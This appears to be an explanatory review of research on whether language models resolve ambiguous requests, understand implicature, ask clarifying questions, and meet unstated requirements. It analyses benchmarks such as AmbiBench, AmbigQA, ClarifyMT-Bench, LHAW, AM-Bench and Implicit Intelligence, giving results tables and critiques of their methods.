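To test whether such practice would help, they trained plain davinci on just 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the six tasks and tested it on the other two. It matched text-davinci-002 overall and seemed to do better over the first eight examples. As a control, they trained davinci on similar prompts in which only one feature varied, so there was nothing to disambiguate, and it did not improve.

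The control shows that davinci needed more than practice with the format. It had also never trained on the features in the test, so it must have learned something general about choosing between two features. But the new tasks had the same structure as the old ones, with two features in a short sentence and a choice of two letters. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a little practice can teach this kind of inference, but only weak evidence that the model would interpret an unclear email better.

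*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) later tested a much smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, on a related task. The model had to infer from ten examples that it should put verbs into the past tense. Verbs like "cut" don't change in the past tense, so examples using them could also mean that the model should copy the word. Even when seven of the ten examples were ambiguous in this way, the model's accuracy was 95 per cent. The past tense is a far more familiar rule than AmbiBench's arbitrary letters, so 2 billion parameters may not be enough for AmbiBench.

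### Answers that imply yes or no

Ambiguity can also come from what a speaker leaves out. If someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the reply is "I wore gloves", the implied answer is no. Linguists call this kind of implied meaning an implicature.

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested models on 600 exchanges like this one. For most models, they counted an answer as correct if the model assigned the exchange a higher probability with the right ending ("which means yes" or "which means no") than with the wrong one. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and people averaged 86.2 per cent.

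The table shows accuracy in per cent. The four models in OpenAI's 001 series run from smallest to largest.

| Model | Post-training | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion | None | 57.7 | 68.7 |
| Cohere, 52 billion | None | 58.5 | 65.1 |
| T0, 11 billion | One instruction per dataset | 55.6 | 47.0 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | One instruction per dataset | 60.8 | 61.7 |
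| Cohere command, 52 billion | One instruction per example | 60.2 | 75.4 |
| text-ada-001, size unpublished | One instruction per example | 56.5 | 57.6 |
| text-babbage-001, size unpublished | One instruction per example | 64.5 | 66.1 |
| text-curie-001, size unpublished | One instruction per example | 69.0 | 71.3 |
| text-davinci-001, size unpublished | One instruction per example | 72.3 | 74.5 |
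| GPT-4, size unpublished | One instruction per example | 81.8 | 82.0 |

Ruis and colleagues conclude that example-level instruction tuning, in which each training example has its own instruction, matters for understanding implicature. They suggest it works because the instructions are so varied. Training on dialogue was not enough, since BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained this way, scored only 53.4 per cent.

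The researchers acknowledge that this was not a controlled test. The two models with one instruction per dataset were fairly small, and OpenAI kept many details of its training secret. The best comparison is between the two Cohere models, because one is a further-trained version of the other. They scored almost the same without examples, but with five examples the further-trained model led by about 10 points. Examples with random labels helped it just as much, so the examples probably showed it what form of answer to give rather than teaching it about implicature.

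In OpenAI's 001 series, accuracy rose with every increase in model size. Without examples in the prompt, no other series with published sizes improved significantly as its models got larger. With examples, some base models improved with size, but less steeply than the Cohere models with example-level tuning. Post-training therefore seems to have increased the benefit of size here, as it did in AmbiBench.

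But this time human-feedback training also helped smaller models. With no examples, text-curie-001 scored 69.0 per cent, well above plain GPT-3's 57.7. Everyday conversation may be closer to these models' post-training data than rules about X and Y are, though nobody has tested this. Part of the advantage also came from recognising the task. Text-babbage-001 beat plain GPT-3 by almost 7 points without examples but was slightly behind it with five.

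GPT-4 reached 86.5 per cent, level with the average person, when the examples included step-by-step reasoning. Models persistently got one exchange wrong, in which the question "Is there a bus I can get to the station?" is answered with "You can't rely on it", implying that there is a bus. GPT-4 missed this in all six wordings of the prompt without reasoning, but got it right in five with reasoning. Adding reasoning to the examples lowered text-davinci-001's score from 74.5 to 67.3 per cent.

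GPT-4's lead over Cohere's trained model came mostly from implicatures that need little context, such as "some" implying "not all". The two models did about equally well on implicatures that depend on the situation, such as turning down a nightcap by mentioning an early start.

### Newer base models do better

Ruis and colleagues extended a line through the scores of the two largest GPT-3 models and estimated that a base model like GPT-3 would need 642 billion parameters to match people on their test. Later results show that such a line has little predictive value. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, repeated the test without examples on newer base models. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 71.7 per cent at 7 billion parameters and 75.5 per cent at 32 billion. Both scores are far above GPT-3's 57.7 per cent but below the human average.

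Larger models still scored higher within a family. Qwen3 base models, all pretrained on the same data, scored 63.8 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters, 67.3 at 1.7 billion and 69.5 at 4 billion. Much of the progress since GPT-3 must therefore come from something other than size, and Yu and colleagues attribute it to larger and better pretraining data. The exchanges have also been public since 2020, so some of them may be in newer models' pretraining data.

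Yu and colleagues also wrote a harder test, in which the model has to explain why a speaker chose one reply over another with much the same meaning. For example, someone asked whether they are going to the gym might admit to having been lazy or joke that they never do anything else on a Friday. An LLM judge compared each model's explanations before and after post-training, and the table shows the percentage of the time it preferred the post-trained version to the base model. The final version also had preference training with DPO.

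| Model | After instruction tuning | After DPO as well |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 73 | 89 |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 72 | 90 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 43 | 86 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 74 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 61 | 89 |

By comparison, the larger Llama model beat the smaller one 66 per cent of the time. On this test, full post-training made a bigger difference than a nearly ninefold increase in parameters. But the judge compared short essays, and post-training makes models better at writing those. The judge agreed fairly well with two human raters, but they too may have favoured a clearer explanation over a more perceptive one. At 32 billion parameters, the base model beat the instruction-tuned one, which is another reason not to assume that post-training improves understanding uniformly.

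### Whether people still do better

Two small studies differ on how much size matters. In *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), larger models came closer to people's interpretations, while smaller ones did well on some kinds of implicature and badly on others. In *PRiME* (2025), which used text about mental health, Qwen3 4B, a small model, scored 77 per cent on implicature, compared with a human score of 78 per cent that came from only two students.

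Newer and larger tests show a wider gap between models and people. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) kept a question the same and changed the situation around it. For example, when a timid guest asks a host sitting by an open window "Don't you feel cold?", the guest probably wants the window closed. The models had to choose the intended meaning from five options, each of which would fit the question in some situation. On 400 difficult items, GPT-5 nano scored 45 per cent, GPT-5 mini 56 and GPT-5 62. OpenAI's older o3 scored highest among the models, with 67, while people averaged 88.

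This human score was bound to be high, because an item entered the test only if at least four of five people chose the same meaning, and that meaning then counted as correct. Arai and Ren also picked the 400 items partly because models had disagreed with people about them. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82 per cent, though it had written the situations and the possible meanings.

The models often erred by reading too much into a situation. In one item, a confident older sibling asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose the meaning that the younger sibling clearly couldn't manage alone. Arai and Ren found that models repeatedly inferred hostility from a single detail when people gave the speaker the benefit of the doubt.

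Prompts that guided the model through the question, the situation and the speaker's likely intention helped small models most. On the full set, the best guidance raised GPT-5 nano's score from 41 to 73 per cent and GPT-5 mini's from 71 to 81, but had little or no effect on larger models. Nano's gain may be overstated, because its starting score was oddly lower than its score on the difficult items. Still, larger models seem to do better partly because they consider the situation and the speaker's likely intention without being told to.

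*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise an implicature and then notice when the speaker withdraws it. For example, if someone offers to help and is told that Cai was looking for a person to buy drinks, the reply implies that they could buy the drinks. The speaker withdraws that implicature by adding that Cai must have found somebody by now.

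In the first part of the test, the model had to say whether the implied meaning was true. In the second part, the model passed if it gave that meaning a lower probability after the speaker's extra remark. The table shows the results as percentages. "Short dialogues" are two-line exchanges from earlier tests, and "phone calls" are real conversations.

| Model | Accepted the meaning, short dialogues | Accepted it without seeing the dialogue | Noticed the withdrawal, short dialogues | Noticed the withdrawal, phone calls |
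|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 7.6 | 2.1 | 43.8 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.2 | 46.5 | 81.9 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 47.9 | 16.7 | 84.7 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 55.6 | 80.6 | 91.7 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.4 | 83.3 | 88.2 | 68.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.8 | 100.0 | 82.6 | 72.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72.2 | 96.5 | 74.3 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.4 | 95.1 | 83.3 | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 80.6 | 44.4 | 81.9 | 36.0 |
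| People | 91.0 | Not tested | 97.2 | 92.0 |

The correct answer in the first part is always "true", so a model's tendency to say "true" or "false" strongly affects its score. Qwen2.5 3B scored far below chance because it almost always said "false". Gemma 3 4B accepted every meaning when it couldn't see the dialogue, and fewer when it could. The Qwen2.5 models' scores rise steadily with size, but this may be only because the larger ones say "true" more readily. GPT-5.4's score is more convincing, because seeing the dialogue raised it from 44.4 to 80.6 per cent.

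The researchers also scored people differently from the models. People rated how likely each meaning was, and an item counted as recognised if its ratings were above the raters' own averages. This corrects for a person's tendency to give low ratings, but the models' scores were not corrected in this way. On the phone calls, people recognised 78 per cent of the implied meanings and GPT-5.4 recognised 44 per cent, but some of that gap could come from the difference in scoring.

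The second part is a fairer test of most models because it compares each model's answer with its own earlier answer, but it is less fair to GPT-5.4. The researchers estimated that model's probabilities from ten sampled answers, so if all ten initially rejected the implied meaning, the estimate could not fall and the model failed the item. This probably explains why GPT-5.4 detected only half of the withdrawals in phone calls, even when the speaker explicitly denied the implied meaning.

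On this measure, Qwen2.5 improved a great deal between 3 and 32 billion parameters but no further at 72 billion, while Gemma 3 showed no clear trend. Qwen3 14B with reasoning scored highest of the models on the phone calls, at 88 per cent. People scored 92 per cent, a difference of only two of the 50 items.

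## Do more capable models ask when a request is unclear?

More capable models are often better at judging when to ask, but they do not reliably ask more often. How a developer sets up a model can matter more than how capable it is. In one 2026 test, the same model asked questions in 3 per cent of attempts under one piece of controlling software and 47 per cent under another.

### When a question is worth asking

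Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *LHAW* that an ideal agent asks when the expected value of the answer outweighs the drawbacks of asking. A question interrupts the user and delays the work, and too many questions reduce the user's trust in the agent.

Take the earlier request for a note to the neighbours, and suppose the model puts the chance that the user wants a warning about noise at 70 per cent, and the chance that they want an invitation at 30 per cent. A wrong guess costs the user three minutes, because they have to read the note and ask again. Answering a question costs half a minute. Guessing therefore costs 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 minutes on average, so the model should ask. More generally, asking pays if

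$$q\,(1-p)\,L > c$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model's best guess is right, $L$ is the time lost to a wrong guess, $q$ is the probability that the user's reply settles the matter, and $c$ is the time it takes to ask. If earlier messages raise $p$ to 0.9, the expected loss falls to 0.3 minutes and the model should write the warning without asking. It should also guess if the user's replies tend to be so vague that they settle the matter only half the time, since the expected gain from asking is then 0.45 minutes. But if an agent would waste two hours of work by guessing wrongly, a question that takes five minutes is worthwhile even at $p = 0.9$. For a note this short, writing both versions may be better than asking or guessing.

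A more capable model may have less reason to ask because it can guess better, but it may also have more reason to ask because it can identify more possible meanings. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, give the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that can identify only one of the films has no reason to ask which the user means. Tang and colleagues found that larger models could identify more of the valid answers to such questions, though even the strongest model was far from identifying all of them.

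### Recognising ambiguity and acting on it

Many studies use AmbigQA, a set of factual questions that annotators sorted into clear and ambiguous ones. It also includes rewrites of each ambiguous question that have only one meaning. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 ambiguous and 425 clear. In one run, the models responded to the questions, and GPT-5 nano checked whether each response contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. In another, the models only had to say whether each question was ambiguous.

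The table shows the results in per cent. The third column of figures is the difference between the first two, so it would be zero for a model that could not tell ambiguous questions from clear ones.

| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Difference | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 23.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
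| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 41.4 | 19.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 18.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 49.2 | 11.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 60.5 | 4.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 24.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 7.1 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0 | 63.3 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

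Seven of the ten models answered more than 95 per cent of the ambiguous questions, and the lowest rate was 85.7 per cent. None of the models asked clarifying questions often. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the most, but it did so as often for clear questions as for ambiguous ones.

Su and Cardie conclude that models can tell when a question is ambiguous but don't show it. The evidence that they can tell is much weaker than the evidence that they don't show it. GPT-4o labelled 80.3 per cent of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but also 61.9 per cent of the clear ones and about 65 per cent of the versions that annotators had rewritten to remove the ambiguity. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it defined a question as ambiguous if it could refer to different time periods or contexts, as a great many factual questions could. The models could distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones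 to some extent. Four pairs of models each came from a single family, and in three of them (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude) the larger or more capable model was better at this.

The low rate of asking is also less surprising than it looks, because Su and Cardie told the models to answer the questions directly. Their measurements are rough too. GPT-5 nano labelled 99.5 per cent of GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions as containing an answer, none as containing a refusal and 0.3 per cent as containing a question, but only 91.7 per cent as containing an answer and nothing else. These figures are inconsistent by more than seven percentage points, which is larger than any of the asking rates.

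When Su and Cardie added relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt, models asked for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of asking on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3 to 0.3 per cent. GPT-4o also became less likely to call a question ambiguous, whether or not it was. The passages may have made questions look answerable without making them any less ambiguous.

Tang and colleagues have a model list all plausible answers to a question, then write a more specific question for each, such as one that names the 1967 film. The model answers each specific question several times, and an answer counts only if the model gives it reliably. The number of remaining answers helps determine whether the model should answer, ask or decline. This method takes many more calls to the model than asking directly for its opinion of the question.

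Newer models can also notice that a request lacks information and go ahead without asking. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied agents that search the literature and write long reports, including one built on GPT-5.4. They examined 176 cases in which researchers had added information to a query after seeing an answer. The original query had left out the scope in 45 per cent of cases, precise terminology in 37 per cent and preferences about the answer in 33 per cent. When Wen and colleagues removed such details from other queries, the agents often didn't notice, and when they did, they often still went ahead without asking. The reports met users' needs less well, but their citations were no less accurate, so checking the sources would not reveal the problem. However, the agents had tools for finding and reading documents but none for contacting the user.

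### When the user's reply doesn't help

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models choose correctly between asking another question and answering. It starts with 1,020 ambiguous requests, such as "Recommend a good movie", each paired with a clarifying question. Six kinds of simulated user then respond. One replies clearly, one refuses to clarify, and the other four are vague, off topic, contradictory or factually wrong. At each turn, the correct choice is to answer if the user has replied clearly or refused to clarify, and otherwise to ask.

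The table gives the percentage of correct choices for four pairs of models. The models in each of the first two pairs differ in size, and the last two pairs each compare a general model with a reasoning model from the same developer. The column for unhelpful replies shows the average across the four unhelpful users.

| Model | Asked at the start | Answered after a clear reply | Asked again after an unhelpful reply | Answered after a refusal |
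|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.4 | 48.3 | 83.6 | 44.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.1 | 70.4 | 88.4 | 39.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.4 | 96.6 | 44.5 | 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78.9 | 93.8 | 73.6 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.7 | 69.2 | 80.7 | 40.7 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 71.8 | 55.9 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.7 | 70.0 | 82.8 | 31.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84.6 | 68.0 | 73.6 | 49.1 |

Averaged over the six users, the larger model in both families chose correctly more often after the first reply (77.1 against 71.2 per cent for Llama, and 74.7 against 57.9 per cent for Qwen). The small Qwen model usually asked once and then answered whatever the user said, so it did well with clear users and badly with unhelpful ones. But both larger models were more likely than the smaller ones to ask another question when someone had declined to answer the first.

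Reasoning models had no consistent advantage. At the start, R1 asked more often than V3, but o3 asked less often than GPT-4.1. After the first reply, both reasoning models made more wrong choices overall. Prompting small models to reason step by step also had mixed effects. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average from 71.2 to 64.7 per cent but raised Qwen2.5 7B's from 57.9 to 66.4 per cent.

Luo and colleagues also report that accuracy fell with each turn, but their figures may exaggerate the decline. They give o3 a score of 71.8 per cent on the first turn and 46.1 on the second, although its average for choices after the first reply was 64.2. Multiplying 71.8 per cent by 64.2 per cent gives 46.1, and the other nine models' scores fit the same calculation closely. The researchers therefore seem to have counted the second turn as correct only if the model had also chosen correctly on the first.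 Measured separately, second-turn accuracy was lower than first-turn accuracy for eight of the ten models and higher for two. Three models' published scores also rose between the second turn and the third.

### What agents gain from each question

A chatbot's wrong guess wastes one reply, but an agent may do hours of work based on its guess. Pu and colleagues took tasks from three existing benchmarks and had a language model find details whose removal might make each task fail. They deleted one or two of these details, ran agents on the altered tasks and sorted the 285 they kept by how much the missing details mattered. They then gave five leading models of the time a tool for questioning a simulated user, who knew the missing details and would answer only questions about them.

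The table shows percentages for 100 tasks that require various online tools (MCP-Atlas) and 100 that require repairing software (SWE-Bench Pro). A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The study gives no software-repair result for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Model | Online tools: attempts with a question | Online tools: solved without and with asking | Software repair: attempts with a question | Software repair: solved without and with asking |
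|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 | 47 → 78 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 39 → 71 | 11 | 79 → 79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63 | 46 → 72 | 12 | 69 → 73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 44 → 65 | 0 | 73 → 72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 42 → 74 | 81 | 69 → 91 |

Asking helped a great deal on the first set of tasks, but no model matched its success rate on the complete versions, which was 100 per cent for three of the five models. How often models asked depended more on the kind of task than on the choice of model within a family. Opus and Sonnet asked equally often about online tools. On the third benchmark, which simulates office work, Sonnet asked in 79 per cent of attempts and Opus in 48 per cent.

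Pu and colleagues also divide each model's gain by the number of questions it asked. On the online-tool tasks, Sonnet gained 0.17 percentage points per question and GPT-5.2 only 0.07. Both gained 32 points in total, so GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions for the same benefit. But this measure favors models that ask few questions. On software repair, GPT-5.2 asked far more than the others and was the only one to gain much. Whether that gain justified the extra questions depends on how much each question burdens the user, which the study does not quantify.

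Pu and colleagues also varied how available the user seemed, telling Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help or that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. With the original prompt, Sonnet asked 186 questions and the share of intermediate goals it met rose by 23.3 percentage points. When told the user was busy, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points, and when told the user was waiting, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. Going from 124 questions to 186 therefore added about 0.11 points per extra question, while going from 186 to 266 added only about 0.03. Sonnet seems to have dropped some useful questions when the user was busy and added many of little value when the user was waiting.

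These gains are probably larger than most users would see. Agents had consistently failed half of the online-tool tasks without the missing detail, and the simulated user always had the answer.

### How much work could questions rescue?

Huang and colleagues tested a wider range of gaps with AM-Bench, running five models in four harnesses for a total of 20,160 runs. A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent, assembling its prompt and carrying out its tool calls. Unclear goals mostly kept agents from finishing, while unclear constraints mostly led them to break rules.

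Agents received no reply to their questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated what a reply would have been worth. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task:

$$J^{\text{ask}} = (1-C)\,J + C\,F$$

$C$ is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 otherwise. $J$ is 1 if the agent finished the task and kept to the constraints, and 0 otherwise. $F$ is its success rate over three runs of the complete version. If an agent asked a question and did not finish the task, but succeeded in two of its three runs of the complete version, its score rises from 0 to 0.67. If it never asked, its score stays the same.

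The table shows the averages in per cent. Agents succeeded in 76.5 per cent of runs when the request was complete.

| What was wrong with the request | Runs with a question | Success, measured | Success, estimated with replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | 13.2 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Missing goal | 31.8 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Ambiguous context | 11.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Missing context | 15.6 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
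| Ambiguous constraints | 5.8 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Missing constraints | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Replies would have helped most when the goal was missing, which is also the easiest gap to notice. Even then, about two-thirds of runs contained no question, so the estimate stays far below 76.5. Agents rarely asked about missing constraints, which are hard to notice when nothing in the request suggests that they exist. In Huang and colleagues' printed example, the request without constraints even invited the agent to use any validation material that looked useful, and the program then marked it down for opening that material. The zero in the last row is therefore weak evidence about the agents' judgment.

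The estimate is also optimistic about the questions that agents did ask, because it assumes that the reply supplied all the missing information and that the agent then worked as well as if it had known from the start. It also does not count any rule the agent had broken before asking.

AM-Bench has two pairs of models from the same family. The table gives the percentage of unclear requests on which each model asked a question, with the more advanced model second in each pair.

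| Harness | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 12.6 | 8.9 | 7.2 | 13.1 |
| NanoBot | 9.5 | 13.4 | 4.6 | 9.6 |
| NullClaw | 33.0 | 47.3 | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| OpenClaw | 8.7 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 19.4 |

Sol asked more often than Luna with every harness, though with NullClaw the difference was tiny. DeepSeek's Pro model asked more than Flash with two harnesses and less with the other two. Changing the harness made a much bigger difference to Pro, whose rate of asking went from 3 to 47 per cent.

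The two pairs also differ in how often they succeeded on unclear requests. Sol succeeded more often than Luna (17.0 per cent against 13.6), but Pro succeeded less often than Flash (19.5 per cent against 24.8). Pro may just have been too slow. Each run had a five-minute limit, and Pro ran out of time in 17.5 per cent of these runs, compared with 0.3 per cent for Flash.

### Training models to ask

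Su and Cardie suggest that models answer too readily because training rewards responses that people rate as helpful. The request for a note to the neighbours shows how this could happen in RLHF. Suppose that raters compare a finished warning with the question "Is this an invitation or a warning?" The 70 per cent who want a warning prefer the warning, and the rest prefer the question. A reward model fitted to these comparisons scores the warning about 0.85 points above the question, and further training then makes the model more likely to write the warning at once. Yet a question followed by the right note would have satisfied everyone. Ratings of single replies miss this benefit because it comes in the next turn.

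Su and Cardie did not test this explanation. It also can't hold for all post-trained models, since GPT-5.2 asked in 97 per cent of its attempts at the online-tool tasks when it had a tool for asking.

If the problem is that raters see only one reply, training could take account of what follows it. Tang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zhang, Knox and Choi used simulated future turns of a conversation to train a model to choose between asking and answering. In the example, the simulation would continue past the question to a note that suits each user, so training could reward the question for that result. The researchers checked the trained model's choices against labels marking each request as ambiguous or not. This is a reasonable test of whether a model asks about the right requests, but it doesn't test whether each question was worth the interruption, because the labels don't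 include how likely each meaning is or how bad a wrong guess would be. Tang and colleagues also cite ACT, a method that trains models to make the same choice over several turns.

Luo and colleagues changed models' choices without any training, using a system called ClarifyAgent. It prompts a model to list the information it has and what is missing, identify the type of user, and then decide. After the first reply, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 71.2 to 88.4 per cent and Qwen2.5 7B's from 57.9 to 88.0, which put both ahead of every larger model in the test. The small models could evidently choose much better than they did by default. But the prompts had them sort users into the same six types that determined the correct choice, so part of the gain may come from information the prompts gave about how the test worked. The Qwen model scored 81.5 per cent without that step.

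## Do larger models meet requirements that nobody stated?

An agent can ask only about gaps it notices, and people leave many requirements unstated. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) explains this with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give only as much information as the listener needs. In the most detailed test of such requirements, larger models scored 6 to 11 percentage points higher than smaller ones from the same family. Scores often differed by more than that between one release and the next, and some newer models did much worse than the ones they replaced.

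### A request to share earbuds

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 tasks on a simulated iPhone. In one task, the user and a colleague want to listen to a podcast, each wearing one of the colleague's AirPods, and the user asks the agent to connect the AirPods. An agent that took the request literally would connect them and stop.

Two settings on the phone would then spoil the result. In stereo, each earbud plays a different channel, so each listener would miss part of the sound. The agent can fix this by turning on mono audio, which plays both channels in both earbuds. The balance is set to 0.85, where 0.5 is the centre and 1 is fully right, so one listener would hear the podcast much more quietly than the other. Turning on mono audio also pauses the podcast, so the agent has to resume it.

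The user mentions none of this, and the agent can't see the settings until it checks them. GPT-5 passed the task in eight steps. It connected the AirPods, read the audio settings, turned on mono audio, centred the balance and resumed the podcast. Across 11 models, agents turned on mono audio 89 per cent of the time but also centred the balance only 11 per cent.

The tasks come in four categories:

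| Category | Tasks | Example of a request | Unstated requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | 70 | Turn on Do Not Disturb, during a medical appointment | Let emergency contacts through |
| Catastrophic risk | 56 | Delete old documents to free up space | Keep active projects and files with no backup |
| Privacy and security | 46 | Forward an email thread to a new supplier | Remove internal comments about pricing |
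| Accessibility | 33 | Set up video calls with my grandmother, from a user with impaired vision | Turn on larger text, high contrast and voice guidance |

The language model Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone, using a file that lists the apps and settings, the effect of every action, and hidden rules such as the one that pauses the podcast. The agent sees only the request and the available actions, and takes up to 50 actions, one at a time. GPT-5.2 then checks the agent's actions and the phone's final state against at least three criteria, all of which the agent must meet to pass.

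### How much size helped

The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model passed, with the 95 per cent interval in brackets. The last column gives the difference in percentage points.

| Smaller and larger model | Smaller | Larger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, 120B | 9.8 (5.7 to 13.9) | 16.1 (11.0 to 21.2) | 6.3 ± 6.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout, Maverick | 11.2 (7.0 to 15.4) | 18.0 (12.9 to 23.1) | 6.8 ± 6.6 |
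| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | 28.3 (22.2 to 34.4) | 39.5 (32.7 to 46.3) | 11.2 ± 9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Pro | 30.2 (24.1 to 36.3) | 38.5 (32.2 to 44.8) | 8.3 ± 8.8 |

The intervals overlap in all four pairs, though only slightly for Claude. Overlap does not rule out a real difference, because chance is unlikely to push one score up and the other down by the full amount. If the two scores have margins of $m_1$ and $m_2$ and their errors are independent, the margin of the difference is

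$$m = \sqrt{m_1^2 + m_2^2}$$

By this measure, the differences for the Claude and Llama pairs are larger than chance would usually produce, and those for the other two pairs are slightly too small to meet that standard. The true margins of error are probably a little smaller, because both models in a pair attempted the same tasks and a hard task tends to lower both scores. Averaged over the four pairs, the larger model led by about 8 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

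The larger model also did better in 15 of the 16 comparisons within a single category. The exception was catastrophic risk, where Gemini 3 Flash passed one more task than Pro. The biggest gain was in privacy and security, where Claude Sonnet passed 17.4 per cent of tasks and Opus 41.3 per cent.

These figures don't show that larger models are better at working out what people leave unsaid. An agent also fails if it can't carry out the stated part of the request, and smaller models may be worse at operating a phone. GPT-OSS 20B met 44.5 per cent of the criteria on average but met all of them in only 9.8 per cent of tasks. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter could have separated inferring requirements from carrying them out by running each task again with every requirement stated, as Huang and colleagues did in AM-Bench. Also, model sizes are published for only the first two pairs.

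### What the agents failed to check

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 attempts in which an agent met some but not all of the criteria and could have discovered what it was missing. Many of the agents had acted without first checking their environment. Across eight models, agents made this kind of mistake in 73 per cent of the relevant tasks. In one task, a user wants captions during a lecture, and most agents turned on captions on the phone. The phone was sending its output to an Apple TV in the lecture room, which has its own caption settings, and a single query would have revealed this. Gemini 3 Flash, the smaller of the two Gemini models, made the query and turned on captions on the Apple TV.

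Other agents changed one setting but not another that it depended on. When a user at a theatre rehearsal asked for a visual alert for calls, agents turned on the flashing light but not the separate setting that lets it flash when the phone is silent. Agents also made permanent changes for temporary needs, such as reducing motion on the whole phone for a two-hour video-editing session without arranging to change it back.

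In the captions task, an agent may understand that captions should appear on the screen people are watching, but fail only because it didn't check which screen that was. So a low score can result from either poor understanding or a habit of acting too soon. A developer could change that habit through training without making the model larger.

This may also explain why extra reasoning made so little difference. When Sirdeshmukh and Wetter gave six models more room to reason, the pass rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by about 1.5 percentage points, while those of the other four fell by between 0.5 and 3.4 points. All of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. An agent that reasons more might remember to check the audio balance, but it can't work out the current setting by reasoning alone.

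### Newer models were not always better

The table shows how the scores changed across releases. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 come from Labelbox's *Implicit intelligence*, a leaderboard dated March 2026 that uses the same 205 tasks.

| Model | Tasks passed (%) | Criteria met (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 49.4 |
| GPT-5 | 44.9 | 71.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.5 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.7 | 62.3 |
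| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3 | 72.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5 | 68.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7 | 74.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, more reasoning | 53.2 | 75.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, more reasoning | 45.9 | 69.2 |

GPT-5.1 passed 24.4 percentage points fewer tasks than GPT-5, a drop far too large to be chance and about three times the average difference between the smaller and larger models above. GPT-5.2 recovered less than 60 per cent of the loss. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter suggest that the ability to meet unstated requirements depends more on what a developer emphasises in training than on general capability. The scores fit that explanation, but the study didn't test it, and GPT-5.1 might instead have done worse because it is smaller than GPT-5.

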